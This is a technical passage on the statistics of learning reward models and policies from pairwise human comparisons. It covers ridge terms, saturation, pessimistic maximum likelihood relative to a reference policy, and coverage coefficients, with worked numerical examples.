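Han and colleagues show that if judges compare each pair at most once and the graph is well connected, the resistance between two responses is close to one over the first response's count plus one over the second's. This treats each comparison as a wire of conductance 1, so for evenly matched responses the variance is four times the resistance. In the complete graph in the table, where every response appears 190 times, this rule gives a variance of 0.042, close to the true 0.04. On the path, the two end responses appear 100 times each and the rule gives 0.08, but the true variance is 0.76. Absolute coverage is therefore a good guide in a well-connected graph, but a learner who relies on it elsewhere can be far too confident.

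### A ridge term does not measure a level

No number of comparisons gives a finite variance for a level, such as the utility of A alone. Software will often report a finite error bar anyway, because it adds a ridge term to make the matrix invertible. For the original five-response file, adding λ to each diagonal entry of the information matrix gives these variances:

| λ | Level of A | D against B | A against B |
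|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 83 | 0.040 |

The variance for A against B hardly changes, because it comes from labels. The other two variances grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so they depend almost entirely on the analyst's choice of λ. In the electrical picture, the ridge term connects every response to an imaginary response with a utility of zero, through a wire of conductance λ. The error bar on the level of A measures the strength of these wires. They also make D seem comparable with B, even though no judge linked the two.

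Zhu and colleagues give an example of this with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The responses differ only in the second feature, so with comparisons between them, the squared width z′(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹z for the first response's utility level is 1/λ + 1/(1+λ). That is about 101 at λ = 0.01 and about 1,001 at λ = 0.001.

Their full bound doesn't rescue the level either. In a direction of length 1 that the file never varies, the error bar works out to

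C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²Nλ) + B² ).

The error bound grows without limit as λ shrinks. Even with infinite data, it can't fall below C × B, a multiple of the bound the analyst assumed on the weights.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the λB² term, so the bound goes to zero as the file grows even when λ stays fixed. The bound gives no guarantee unless the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D is positive, meaning that the file varies every direction in feature space. With a separate utility for each response, this condition always fails, because raising all the utilities together changes no comparison. If the graph is connected, fixing one response's utility at zero solves the problem. If the graph is disconnected, the condition still fails, and the bound gives no guarantee for A against B even though the file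 measures that difference well. The bound covers the whole weight vector, which is more than a learner needs for estimating only certain differences.

### Lopsided pairs carry little information

The examples so far used evenly matched responses. As the utility gap between two responses grows, p(1−p) shrinks, and each comparison provides less information about the gap.

| Utility gap | Better response wins | p(1−p) | Comparisons for a variance of 0.04 |
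|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 3,760 |

A reward model can be badly wrong about the size of a large utility gap and still predict nearly the right win rate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. For example, gaps of 5 and 8 imply win rates of 99.3% and 99.97%. With either gap, the worse response would win less than once on average in 100 comparisons, so it is hard to tell the two gaps apart from the labels.

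Lopsided pairs are still useful for finding out which response is better. With a true gap of 3 and 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.47, which leaves little doubt about the order. The imprecision becomes a problem when a learner has to compare the size of that gap with gaps on other questions, or uses the pair as a link in a longer path. An indirect estimate can even be more precise than a direct one. If two responses differ by 4, then 100 direct comparisons give a variance of 0.57, while 50 comparisons of each with a response halfway between them in utility give 0.38.

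*Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) notes that as the utility gap between two options grows, the comparisons are more likely to all favor the same option. When they do, the gap has no finite maximum likelihood estimate.

### The curvature factor in the bounds

The general bound handles saturation crudely. It assumes that every pair could be as uninformative as the worst pair the model allows, and γ is the value of p(1−p) for that pair. Zhu and colleagues give two versions of it. The lemma for pairwise comparisons states

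γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)),

but a later theorem, on rankings that the learner splits into pairs, has 2LB in place of LB. The version with 2LB is right. A feature vector of length at most L and a weight vector of length at most B give utilities between −LB and LB, so the gap between two responses can reach 2LB. Zhu and colleagues' own proof of the lemma uses 2LB too, so the LB in its statement looks like a slip. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) derives the same doubled range in a similar setting. (LB would be correct if L bounded the length of the feature differences rather than of the features.)

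The slip matters because the factor is exponential. If utilities lie between −5 and 5, 1/γ is about 150 with LB and about 22,000 with 2LB. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives the same figure of over 22,000 for this range. But some dependence on the range is unavoidable. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is infinite if utilities can be arbitrarily large.

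In Zhu and colleagues' bound, the squared error grows with 1/γ². With utilities between −5 and 5, the bound requires about 30 million times as many comparisons as it would if all pairs were evenly matched. This is much too pessimistic. The proof accounts for the fact that the likelihood curves less for lopsided pairs, but not for the fact that their labels are also less noisy, since the better response nearly always wins. The two effects partly cancel. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has an ellipsoid whose squared radius grows with 1/γ instead, apart from the ridge term and logarithmic factors. That reduces the 30 million to about 5,500.

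Even 5,500 is too high for a file in which only a few pairs are lopsided. One can avoid the worst case by replacing the ellipsoid with the set of all weight vectors whose log-likelihood is within some threshold of the maximum. The shape of this set depends on the pairs actually in the file, so an uninformative pair widens it only in the directions that depend on that pair. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) proves that, for yes/no labels, the threshold need not grow as a power of the bound on the weights. The effective-resistance formula has the same advantage because each wire has its own p(1−p). Han and colleagues show that the large-sample result still holds when a learner estimates those values from the fitted utilities.

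Learners that choose their own pairs can limit the effect of the exponential factor. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm picks two responses that both look good and whose difference is still uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm compares the response with the highest estimated utility against an optimistically chosen rival. Both groups prove that the exponential factor affects only a lower-order part of the total loss during learning, which becomes negligible over many rounds. As learning goes on, both responses tend to be close to the best one, so the pairs become evenly matched and informative. A learner with a fixed dataset can't choose its pairs, so if the data policy mostly paired good answers with terrible ones, its estimates of the gaps between good answers will keep wide error bars.

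## How the reference policy enters pessimistic learning

Comparisons can't give a finite error bound on a utility level, so a pessimistic learner has to bound each policy's advantage over a fixed reference instead of its value. Zhu and colleagues do this for utilities that are linear in known features, and their algorithm is short enough to describe in full.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Let m_π be a policy's average feature vector, taken over contexts and over the policy's own random choices, so that its value is θ′m_π. The learner also needs a reference vector v of the same length. Usually v is the average feature vector of some reference policy, and θ′v is then that policy's value, but the algorithm accepts any vector. It has four steps:

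1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Build the confidence ellipsoid around θ̂, with a radius r equal to the right-hand side of Zhu and colleagues' error bound.
3. Score each policy by the smallest value of θ′(m_π − v) over all weights θ in the ellipsoid.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Step 3 looks like a search, but it has a formula. Write the width of a direction z as

w(z) = √( z′(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹z ).

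The score is then

S(π) = θ̂′(m_π − v) − r × w(m_π − v),

which is the estimated advantage over the reference minus a penalty for uncertainty. (Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero and to have bounded length. The formula ignores both restrictions, which can only lower the score, so the guarantee below still holds.)

### Where the reference cancels

The proof is the two-step argument for reward data with one extra line. Let p be the policy the learner picks and c the comparator, and suppose the ellipsoid contains the true weights θ. Then S(π) is at most θ′(m_π − v) for every policy, and

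V(c) − V(p) = θ′(m_c − v) − θ′(m_p − v)

≤ θ′(m_c − v) − S(p)

≤ θ′(m_c − v) − S(c)

= (θ − θ̂)′(m_c − v) + r × w(m_c − v)

≤ 2r × w(m_c − v).

In the first line, the two θ′v terms cancel, so subtracting θ′v doesn't change the value. The next two lines use the same steps as for reward data, with scores in place of lower bounds, and the last follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

As before, the picked policy p drops out of the bound, and the comparator can be any policy. The bound now depends on m_c − v, the difference between the comparator and the reference, and on how well the file covers that direction. Zhu and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

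Whether the ellipsoid contains the true weights does not depend on v, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every reference vector at once. The learner may therefore choose v after looking at the file.

### A bad reference makes the learner greedy

The choice of v matters even though v cancels, as Zhu and colleagues show with their two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). With v = 0, the penalty on the first response depends on the width for its utility level, and that width grows without limit as λ shrinks. With v = (1, 0), the features of the second response, subtracting v from the first response's features leaves (0, 1), and the width is √(1/(1+λ)), which is never more than 1.

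A loose bound doesn't always mean bad behaviour, but here the algorithm itself changes. Suppose the fitted utility of the first response is 0.3 higher than that of the second, and hold r at 0.5:

| Reference vector | λ | Width, first response | Width, second response | First response's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 10.05 | 10.00 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100.005 | 100.000 | 0.30 |

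With the good reference, the estimated lead of 0.3 is smaller than its error bar of about 0.5, so the learner stays with the second response. With v = 0, both penalties are very large but almost equal, so they nearly cancel when the learner compares the scores. It then picks the first response, as a greedy learner would.

The reason is the square root. When every policy differs from v by the same uncovered amount, each penalty has the form r√(K + q), where K is a huge constant common to all policies and q is the part that depends on the policy. For large K,

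√(K + q) ≈ √K + q / (2√K).

The term √K is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. The part that should separate well-measured policies from badly measured ones is now divided by 2√K, so it almost vanishes. A learner with a bad reference vector therefore gives every policy a very low score, which looks extremely cautious, but it ranks policies almost exactly by their fitted utilities.

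Even a good choice of v can't fix every dataset. If the comparison graph has two components and the reference is in one of them, every response in the other gets a huge penalty. This is appropriate, because no comparisons connect those responses to the reference.

### A floor under the learned policy

Zhan and colleagues extend the method to any class of utility functions and to whole trajectories. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every utility function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a set threshold of the best fit. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

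min over u in the set of [ V_u(π) − V_u(reference) ],

where V_u is the value computed as if u were the true utility.

Without the subtraction, this rule could not distinguish between policies. Lowering u by 100 for every response changes no win rate, so the minimisation could lower u without limit, and all policies would tie at minus infinity. Zhan and colleagues assume that utilities lie between zero and some maximum, which would prevent this. But in a single context, with a class that allows such shifts, the minimisation would still lower each candidate u until its worst response had a utility of zero. The learner would then be measuring every policy against the worst response under each candidate u, which few people would choose as their reference.

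The subtraction also gives a floor. The reference's advantage over itself is zero under every u, so its score is exactly zero. The learner picks the highest score, so its policy p scores at least zero. If the true utility is in the set, then

V(p) − V(reference) ≥ score of p ≥ 0.

The learned policy is therefore no worse than the reference, whatever the data cover. If the comparison data are few or irrelevant, the set is large, almost every other policy has a negative score, and the learner returns the reference. Zhan and colleagues get the same guarantee by taking the reference as the comparator in their general bound, which makes their coverage coefficient zero.

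The floor requires that the class contain the true utility and that judges follow the assumed curve. Otherwise, the set may exclude the true utility. The reference must also be one of the policies the learner can choose, so pessimistic maximum likelihood with an arbitrary v has no floor unless some available policy has v as its average feature vector. If the learner can only estimate the reference's average utility from N samples, Zhan and colleagues add an error term of order √(ln(1/δ)/N).

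The learner also has to solve the max–min problem exactly, which is computationally hard in general. As a practical substitute, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the set with a penalty, so that the learner maximises

min over u of [ V_u(π) − V_u(reference) − β × log-likelihood(u) ].

Training alternates between improving the policy and making u less favourable to it. Each update of u needs one sample from the current policy, one from the reference and one record from the file. The floor becomes softer in this version. Repeating the argument above, with û for the best-fitting utility function and u* for the true one, gives

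V(p) − V(reference) ≥ −β × [ log-likelihood(û) − log-likelihood(u*) ].

The policy can now be worse than the reference, but by at most β times how much better û fits the labels than the true utility does. As β increases, the learner relies more on the fit to the labels and stays less close to the reference.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, build a practical algorithm along these lines. They penalise candidate utility functions for disagreeing with the fitted utility differences on the pairs in the dataset, and they also learn how the environment responds to actions. Their floor is also approximate, because it allows a possible loss relative to the data policy that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. When they removed the reference term in a simulated lever-pulling robot task with 1,000 comparisons, success rates varied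 widely and learning became unstable. This is what one would expect if the minimisation can lower all utilities without penalty, though a single task with three random seeds is weak evidence.

### The same subtraction for a different reason

Subtracting a reference can also help when the data contain rewards and the learner could estimate each policy's value directly. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) do this in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* because pessimistic learners are hard to tune. A pessimistic learner has a setting that controls how far its worst case may depart from the data, and there is no good way to choose it with a fixed dataset. If the learner scores policies by their worst-case values, it improves on the data policy only for some settings. Cheng and colleagues instead score policies by their worst-case advantage over the data policy,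 and prove that with unlimited data the result is never worse than the data policy, whatever the setting.

On one simulated control task, the algorithm beat the data policy for settings from 0.01 to 10, while the version without the subtraction did so only in a narrow range. One intended application is medicine, where it would be unethical to try a new treatment policy without confidence that it is at least as good as the existing one.

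Zhan and colleagues call the resemblance to their own algorithm superficial. That's fair about the motives, since the subtraction is needed to make scores meaningful with comparisons but is an optional safeguard with rewards. But in both cases the floor exists because the reference scores zero under every candidate utility.

### What a greedy learner can lose

A simpler learner would skip the penalty and trust the fitted utilities. Zhu and colleagues construct a case where this goes wrong at every file size. It has one context, true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and four responses, here called W, X, Y and Z:

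| Response | Features | True utility | Appearances in a file of n records |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| X | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| Y | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Z | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

Judges compare W with X in all but one of the records, and X with Y once. X is worse than Y by 1, so it wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If X wins, the fitted weight on the first feature is almost always positive, which makes W look better than Z. The greedy learner then sends W or X and loses at least 1.0 compared with sending Z. Further comparisons of W with X can't correct the mistake, because both have the same first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. As n grows, it settles near 0.27.

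The pessimistic learner avoids this with v = 0, a sensible reference here because it is Y's feature vector. Z differs from Y only in the second feature, which varies in n − 1 records, so Z's width is close to 1 and its penalty shrinks like 1/√n. W and X differ from Y in the first feature, which varies in one record. Their widths grow like √n, which offsets the shrinking radius, so their penalties never shrink to zero. Once the file is large enough for Z's penalty to fall below its estimated advantage of about 0.1, the learner sends Z.

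Z, the best response, never appears in the file, so a count of appearances would give it no coverage. But the difference between Z and Y has the same features as the difference between W and X, which judges compared n − 1 times.

How often does greedy learning fail like this? The example depends on a file that keeps growing without ever repeating the crucial comparison. Chen and Tan, in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, study files in which each compared pair keeps a fixed share of the records. Their learner has no penalty. It converts win rates into utility gaps, combines the gaps with weights that minimise a bound on the variance, and sends the response with the highest estimate. Provided that the compared feature differences span all the differences that matter, its expected loss for large n is at most

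exp( −n / (constant × H) ),

where H is the largest ratio, over all the wrong responses, of the estimate's variance factor to the squared utility gap. This falls much faster than 1/√n, and Chen and Tan prove that no learner can achieve a better order in the exponent. If the differences do not span what is needed, they show that no learner of any kind can drive its loss to zero on every problem.

The two results are compatible. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, the share of X–Y comparisons is 1/n, so H grows in proportion to n and n/H stays about the same. Greedy learning is safe when every relevant difference gets more data as the file grows. A team that keeps collecting labels on the same pairs would eventually meet this condition. Preference files for language models mostly grow by adding new pairs with one label each, so some directions may always have little data, which strengthens the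 case for a penalty.

Chen and Tan also prove that their learner picks the same response whichever response it measures the others against. The reference therefore makes no difference to a greedy learner and affects the decision only through the penalty.

### One file, several references

The file with five responses, A to E, makes the effect of the penalty concrete. Take the version that includes the ten D–B comparisons, with B as the reference, and keep its earlier variances. Suppose the fitted advantages over B are as follows, and let the penalty be two standard errors:

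| Response | Estimated advantage over B | Standard error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.63 | −0.26 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.66 | −0.53 |

The greedy learner sends D, which has the highest estimate. The pessimistic learner sends A, because A's advantage over B is estimated from 100 comparisons and D's from only ten. D may well be better than A, since the estimated difference is 0.4 in D's favour, with a standard error of 0.66.

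A penalty of two standard errors is mild. A learner that searches over many policies needs a multiplier of 3.08, which lowers A's score to −0.02, so the learner keeps B.

A learner that can randomise scores higher on this measure than one that must always send the same response. With the penalty at two standard errors, sending A about 82% of the time and D 18% scores 0.27, while always sending A scores 0.20. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so they partly cancel.

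With v = 0, the learner would score utility levels and would need a ridge term. Adding 0.01 to the diagonal of the information matrix gives A and D penalties of about 9 that differ by only 0.012. D's estimate is higher by 0.4, so the learner picks D. Raising the ridge term to 1 increases the difference in penalties to only 0.06, and the learner still picks D.

Even sensible references can lead to different decisions. The next table keeps the same estimates and the penalty of two standard errors, and changes only the reference:

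| Reference | Response picked | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| B | A | 0.20 |
| C | A | 0.23 |
| D | D | 0 |
| E | E | 0 |

The differences that the learner has to be sure of change from row to row. With D as the reference, the learner would need to be sure that A is better than D, and the ten D–B comparisons are far too few for that. It therefore keeps D, for the same reason it avoided D when B was the reference. In each row, the floor holds if the error bars do, but it is relative to a different response.

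### Choosing a reference

The usual advice is to use the data policy as the reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend the policy that produced one side of the comparisons, so that the learned policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the one behind those responses. This choice also tends to keep the penalties moderate, because the data contain many comparisons with that policy's responses. The learner doesn't need the model itself, since it can average over the responses in the data.

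The data policy must be among the policies the learner can choose. In the five-response file, the data policy sends each response in proportion to how often it appears, for example B 34% of the time and D 18%. Relative to this policy, always sending the same response gives a negative score whichever response is chosen, with D at −0.21 and A at −0.32. A learner that must always send the same response would pick D and would have no guarantee of matching the data policy. A learner that can randomise finds a policy that scores 0.18 by sending A about 57% of the time and D 43%.

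A second option for the reference policy is the system currently in use. The floor then shows whether the new policy could be worse than what customers already get, which is probably what the people running the chatbot care about most. But the file may contain few comparisons relevant to the current system, for instance if a team downloads a public dataset and its own model writes quite different answers. The penalties will then be large for nearly every alternative, so the learner will keep the current system, which is safe but means the team has gained nothing from the data.

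Zhu and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb: set v to the most common feature vector in the file, so that the data cover more of the differences. This is easy to compute, and in the five-response file it selects B, which appears in 210 of the 310 records. But the rule can fail in their own example, where the most common response is X, which appears in every record. With X as the reference, the learner soon estimates accurately that W is better by about 0.1. Y and Z differ from X in the first feature, which varies only once in the file, so their penalties never shrink. However large the file becomes, the learner sends W and loses 1.0 against Z. With Y as the reference, it sends the best response, even though Y appears only once.

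The bound contains the width w(m_c − v), so a good reference makes this width small when c is a policy worth competing with. A response's frequency therefore isn't quite the right criterion for choosing a reference. A team can compute the widths without the labels. It can list a few policies it believes are good and check which of several possible references gives the smallest widths for them.

It can also run the learner more than once, using the policy from each run as the reference for the next. All the floors hold at the same time whenever the confidence set contains the true utility, so each new policy is at least as good as the one before. In the five-response file, a learner that always sends one response moves from B to A and stays there, but if it starts at D, it stays at D.

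## How relative coverage is measured

The guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood depends on the comparator and the reference only through the width w(m_c − v). This width measures relative coverage, but only for utilities that are linear in known features. A more general coefficient measures it for any class of utility functions. When both responses in every pair come from the same data policy, that coefficient has a bound that depends only on the policies' probabilities.

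### Linear utilities

Let v be the reference policy's average feature vector, m_ref, and set the ridge term to zero. The width is then the linear coefficient

C_lin = √( (m_c − m_ref)′ Σ_D⁻¹ (m_c − m_ref) ).

Zhan and colleagues restate Zhu and colleagues' guarantee in these terms. To lose at most ε against the comparator, the learner needs a number of comparisons of order

C_lin² × d × exp(4LB) × ln(1/δ) / ε².

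So the amount of data needed is proportional to C_lin². With one context and a separate utility for each response, C_lin² for two responses joined by a single direct link is the number of records in the file divided by the number of comparisons on that link, and the values add along a path. The table gives these values for the five-response file, in which ten of the 310 records compare D with B. A response's absolute coefficient is one divided by its share of all appearances.

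| Comparator | Absolute coefficient | C_lin² relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| C | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| D | 5.6 | 31 |
| E | 6.2 | 34.1 |

By absolute coverage, D looks slightly better than A. Relative to B, D needs ten times as much data.

Doubling the comparisons on every pair doesn't change C_lin, because the bound already accounts for the number of comparisons through N.

### Any class of utility functions

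A neural network has no fixed feature vector to put into this formula. Zhan and colleagues therefore define a coefficient directly in terms of errors. Take any candidate utility function u in the class, let u* be the true utility, and write

e(x, a) = u*(x, a) − u(x, a)

for the amount by which the candidate underestimates a response. The coefficient C_r is the largest value, over all candidates in the class, of

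( E_comparator[e] − E_reference[e] ) / √( E_pairs[ (e(x, a) − e(x, b))² ] ),

or zero if this is never positive. The numerator is the amount by which the candidate underestimates the comparator's advantage over the reference. The denominator is its root-mean-square error on pairs like those in the file. Labels limit the denominator, while the guarantee needs a limit on the numerator. C_r is large when some candidate predicts the comparisons well but is badly wrong about the difference that matters.

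The numerator has no absolute value because, in the proof, a pessimistic learner can do worse than the comparator only by underestimating the comparator's advantage, and overestimating it does no harm.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Zhan and colleagues' learner then satisfies

V(c) − V(p) ≤ constant × C_r × κ × √( ln(𝒩/δ) / N ).

Here κ plays the role of 1/γ in the earlier bounds, and 𝒩 measures the size of the class. For linear utilities, ln 𝒩 is about d, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee assumes that the class contains the true utility and that utilities are bounded. A small C_r isn't enough by itself, because ln 𝒩 would be enormous for a class with a separate free utility for every answer to every prompt.

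For linear utilities, C_r is at most C_lin. A candidate's error on the comparator–reference difference is at most C_lin times its root-mean-square error on the pairs in the file, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used to get error bars from the confidence ellipsoid. (Zhan and colleagues define C_r with an average over the data distribution, but note that their proofs also work with an average over the file.) The two coefficients are equal unless the class excludes the weights that make the inequality tight.

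Excluding weights can greatly reduce the data requirement. In the file where length and politeness nearly always varied together, C_lin is 9.0 for a long, curt answer relative to a short, polite one. If the team already knows the weight on politeness, only the weight on length can be wrong. Length varies by one unit in every pair, so C_r is 1 and the data requirement falls by a factor of 81.

### Three properties of the general coefficient

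C_r is zero when the comparator and the reference are the same policy. Zhan and colleagues point out that this is specific to preference feedback. A density-ratio coefficient for reward data is at least 1, since even the data policy has a ratio of 1 to itself.

The coefficient is also small for policies close to the reference. If a policy follows the reference 90% of the time and some other policy 10% of the time, every numerator is a tenth of what it would be for the other policy alone, so C_r is a tenth as large too. The learner then needs a hundredth of the data for the same error in value.

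If the reference is the policy behind one side of the comparisons, then for every class of utility functions, C_r is at most the square root of the largest density ratio between the comparator and the policy behind the other side. One response in each pair has the same distribution in the numerator and the denominator, so only the other response's distribution changes. By Jensen's inequality, the average error is at most the root-mean-square error, and changing the distribution of one response multiplies the mean square by at most the largest density ratio. The bound can fail for other references. If the reference produces a response that never appears in the data, C_r can be infinite even for a comparator whose responses appear constantly.

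For a restricted class, C_r is often far below this limit. In Zhu and colleagues' example with responses W, X, Y and Z, the best response, Z, has an infinite density ratio, but its linear coefficient relative to Y is close to 1.

### Two draws from the same data policy

Teams often sample both responses from one model. In that case the denominator of C_r has a simple form. Fix a context and let a and b be independent draws from μ. Expanding the square gives

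E[ (e(a) − e(b))² ] = E[e(a)²] + E[e(b)²] − 2 E[e(a)] E[e(b)] = 2 Var_μ(e).

The squared error on pairs is twice the variance of the utility error. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* relies on this identity in its proof for preference data. With many contexts, one computes the variance within each context and averages over contexts, as Lee and colleagues do.

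Now take the data policy as the reference. The error in the estimated value difference between a policy π and μ is

Σ_a (π(a) − μ(a)) e(a) = Σ_a μ(a) × ( π(a)/μ(a) − 1 ) × ( e(a) − ē ),

where ē is the average error under μ. Subtracting ē changes nothing because the probabilities of both policies sum to one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this error is at most

√( Σ_a μ(a) ( π(a)/μ(a) − 1 )² ) × √Var_μ(e).

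Let C be the mean of (π/μ)² under μ. Expanding the square inside the first root gives C − 2 + 1, so the first factor is √(C − 1). C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence of π from μ, which is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Reward labels limit the whole mean squared error E_μ[e²], including the part due to ē. Applying the same inequality to V(π) alone then gives a factor of √C instead of √(C − 1). Reward labels also limit the variance, because a variance never exceeds the corresponding mean square, a fact that Lee and colleagues use.

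The variance is half the squared pair error, so the factor is √((C − 1)/2) in the units of C_r. If the class allows any utility function, some candidate makes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality tight, so C_r equals this factor. C_lin also equals it when every response has its own utility and the file contains each pair in its expected proportion.

This calculation refines Zhan and colleagues' remark that, for an unrestricted class, the coefficient becomes the square root of the largest density ratio. The coefficient can reach that value if one side of every comparison is the same response, but it is always smaller when both responses are drawn independently from one policy.

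The dependence on C − 1 isn't just a product of the proof. Zhan and colleagues show that, for any C above 1 and a suitable distribution on one side of the pairs, every learner has a worst-case expected loss of at least the order of

min( C − 1, √((C − 1)/N) ),

even if it knows that distribution. In this result, C is the largest density ratio, not the mean.

Some bounds have C where this derivation has C − 1. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, bound the average absolute error on pairs with one response from π and one from μ. Absolute errors don't cancel, so this average stays positive even when π and μ are identical, and the factor is of order √C. They define the chi-squared divergence with an extra factor of one half, so in their notation C is 1 plus twice the divergence. Their training method, chi-squared preference optimization, penalises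 this divergence.

### A worked example with three responses

Suppose the data policy μ answers the password question with the steps 70% of the time, the link 25% and the joke 5%. For a policy that always sends the same response, C is one over that response's probability under μ. Always sending the steps gives C − 1 = 1/0.70 − 1 = 0.43, and always sending the joke gives C − 1 = 1/0.05 − 1 = 19.

The derivation extends to any reference. Replacing μ(a) by ref(a) in the value difference changes the first factor to the square root of

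S = Σ_a (π(a) − ref(a))² / μ(a).

The data policy stays in the denominator because it produced the file. The table gives S for four comparators and four references. The last comparator, a modest change to the data policy, sends the steps 80% of the time, the link 18% and the joke 2%.

| Comparator | Reference: data policy | Reference: steps | Reference: link | Reference: joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
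| Always steps | 0.43 | 0 | 5.43 | 21.43 |
| Always link | 3 | 5.43 | 0 | 24 |
| Always joke | 19 | 21.43 | 24 | 0 |
| 80/18/2 mix | 0.05 | 0.19 | 3.61 | 20.25 |

Because the joke is rare, every other comparator has a value above 20 when the joke is the reference. This includes the steps, which make up most of the file.

The table also supports the usual advice to use the data policy as the reference. If a comparator is drawn at random from the first three rows with the data policy's probabilities, the average of S in the data policy's column is 2. For any other reference, the average is higher by that reference's chi-squared divergence from μ, which is 0.43 for the steps and 19 for the joke.

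Small changes to the data policy are much easier to evaluate than large ones. With N comparisons of roughly evenly matched responses, the standard error of an estimated value difference is about √(2S/N). Take N = 1,000 and the earlier utilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.25. Always sending the steps improves on the data policy by 0.030, with a standard error of 0.029. The 80/18/2 mix improves on it by only 0.014, but its standard error is 0.010, so the evidence for the smaller improvement is stronger. (These 1,000 pairs include about 555 that compare a response with itself and carry no information. The formula already allows for them.)

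The mean in C can also differ a lot from the largest density ratio. A policy that doubles the share of jokes to 10% by sending the link less often has a largest ratio of 2, but its C is only 1.06. The largest ratio would also be 2 if the policy had doubled the probability of everything it sends.

### When the pairs are not independent draws

Whether the chi-squared formula holds depends on how the file pairs responses, as well as on how often each one appears. The earlier file has two components, one with the steps and the link and the other with the joke and the pun. If each response makes up a quarter of the appearances, the formula gives S = 8 for the steps relative to the joke, but the true coefficient is infinite. A candidate that is wrong by 10 on both the joke and the pun has an error variance of 25 but makes no error on the compared pairs, so the identity between pair error and variance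 fails.

When the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from different policies, the mean squared pair error is the variance of the error under one policy, plus the variance under the other, plus the squared difference between the two average errors. If this total is small for a strong model compared with a weak one, the variance under each must still be small.

Coverage is harder to analyse when pairs are selected after sampling. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) combined several public datasets to train a model of human preferences. They dropped pairs with equal scores from some datasets, and from another they kept only pairs in which one score was more than twice the other. After this filtering, the frequency of each response no longer determines the coverage. C_lin and C_r still apply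 because they are computed from the pairs themselves.

### Whole trajectories

Judges sometimes compare whole conversations or robot runs. The density ratio of a complete trajectory is the product of the ratios at each step, so it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Zhan and colleagues give examples in which the largest ratio at any step is C and the largest ratio for a trajectory of H steps is C^H. With C = 2 and H = 10, the largest trajectory ratio is 1,024.

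Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is not enough in general, even when a trajectory's utility is a sum over its steps. With at least two steps and any per-step limit C above 1, there are problems on which every learner's expected loss stays above a constant multiple of min(C − 1, 1), no matter how much comparison data it has.

For example, suppose every conversation in the file has two messages, one formal and one friendly, and the friendly message comes first in half of the conversations and second in the other half. Each message is friendly half the time, so the per-step ratio for an always-friendly policy is 2. But the comparisons can show only whether friendliness is worth more in the first message or the second, not whether two friendly messages are better than one.

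*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* nevertheless proves a guarantee based on per-step coverage. The two results are compatible because the guarantee assumes that the data policy chooses each action from the current state alone, which rules out this kind of coordination between steps. If the true utility and every candidate are sums over steps, the squared error in the value difference is then at most

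H × (largest per-step ratio) × Var_μ(e).

Suppose the data policy chooses the tone of each of ten messages by a separate coin flip. The chi-squared divergence of the always-friendly policy is then 1,023. If utility adds up over messages, the actual factor multiplying the variance is only 10, while the general bound gives 20. Assuming additive utility therefore cuts the data requirement about a hundredfold.

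Comparing single actions also avoids the product over steps. Zhan and colleagues consider judges who compare two actions in the same state by how well things would turn out if the best policy then took over. Their coefficient is a ratio of mean squared errors, with one action from the optimal policy and the other chosen uniformly at random. It is finite if the data cover the states that the optimal policy visits, one side of the pairs covers the optimal actions, and the other covers every action. The last requirement is hard to meet for a language model but feasible for a robot with a few possible moves. The result is for a greedy learner, and its guarantee also assumes that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare.

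### Preferences without a utility

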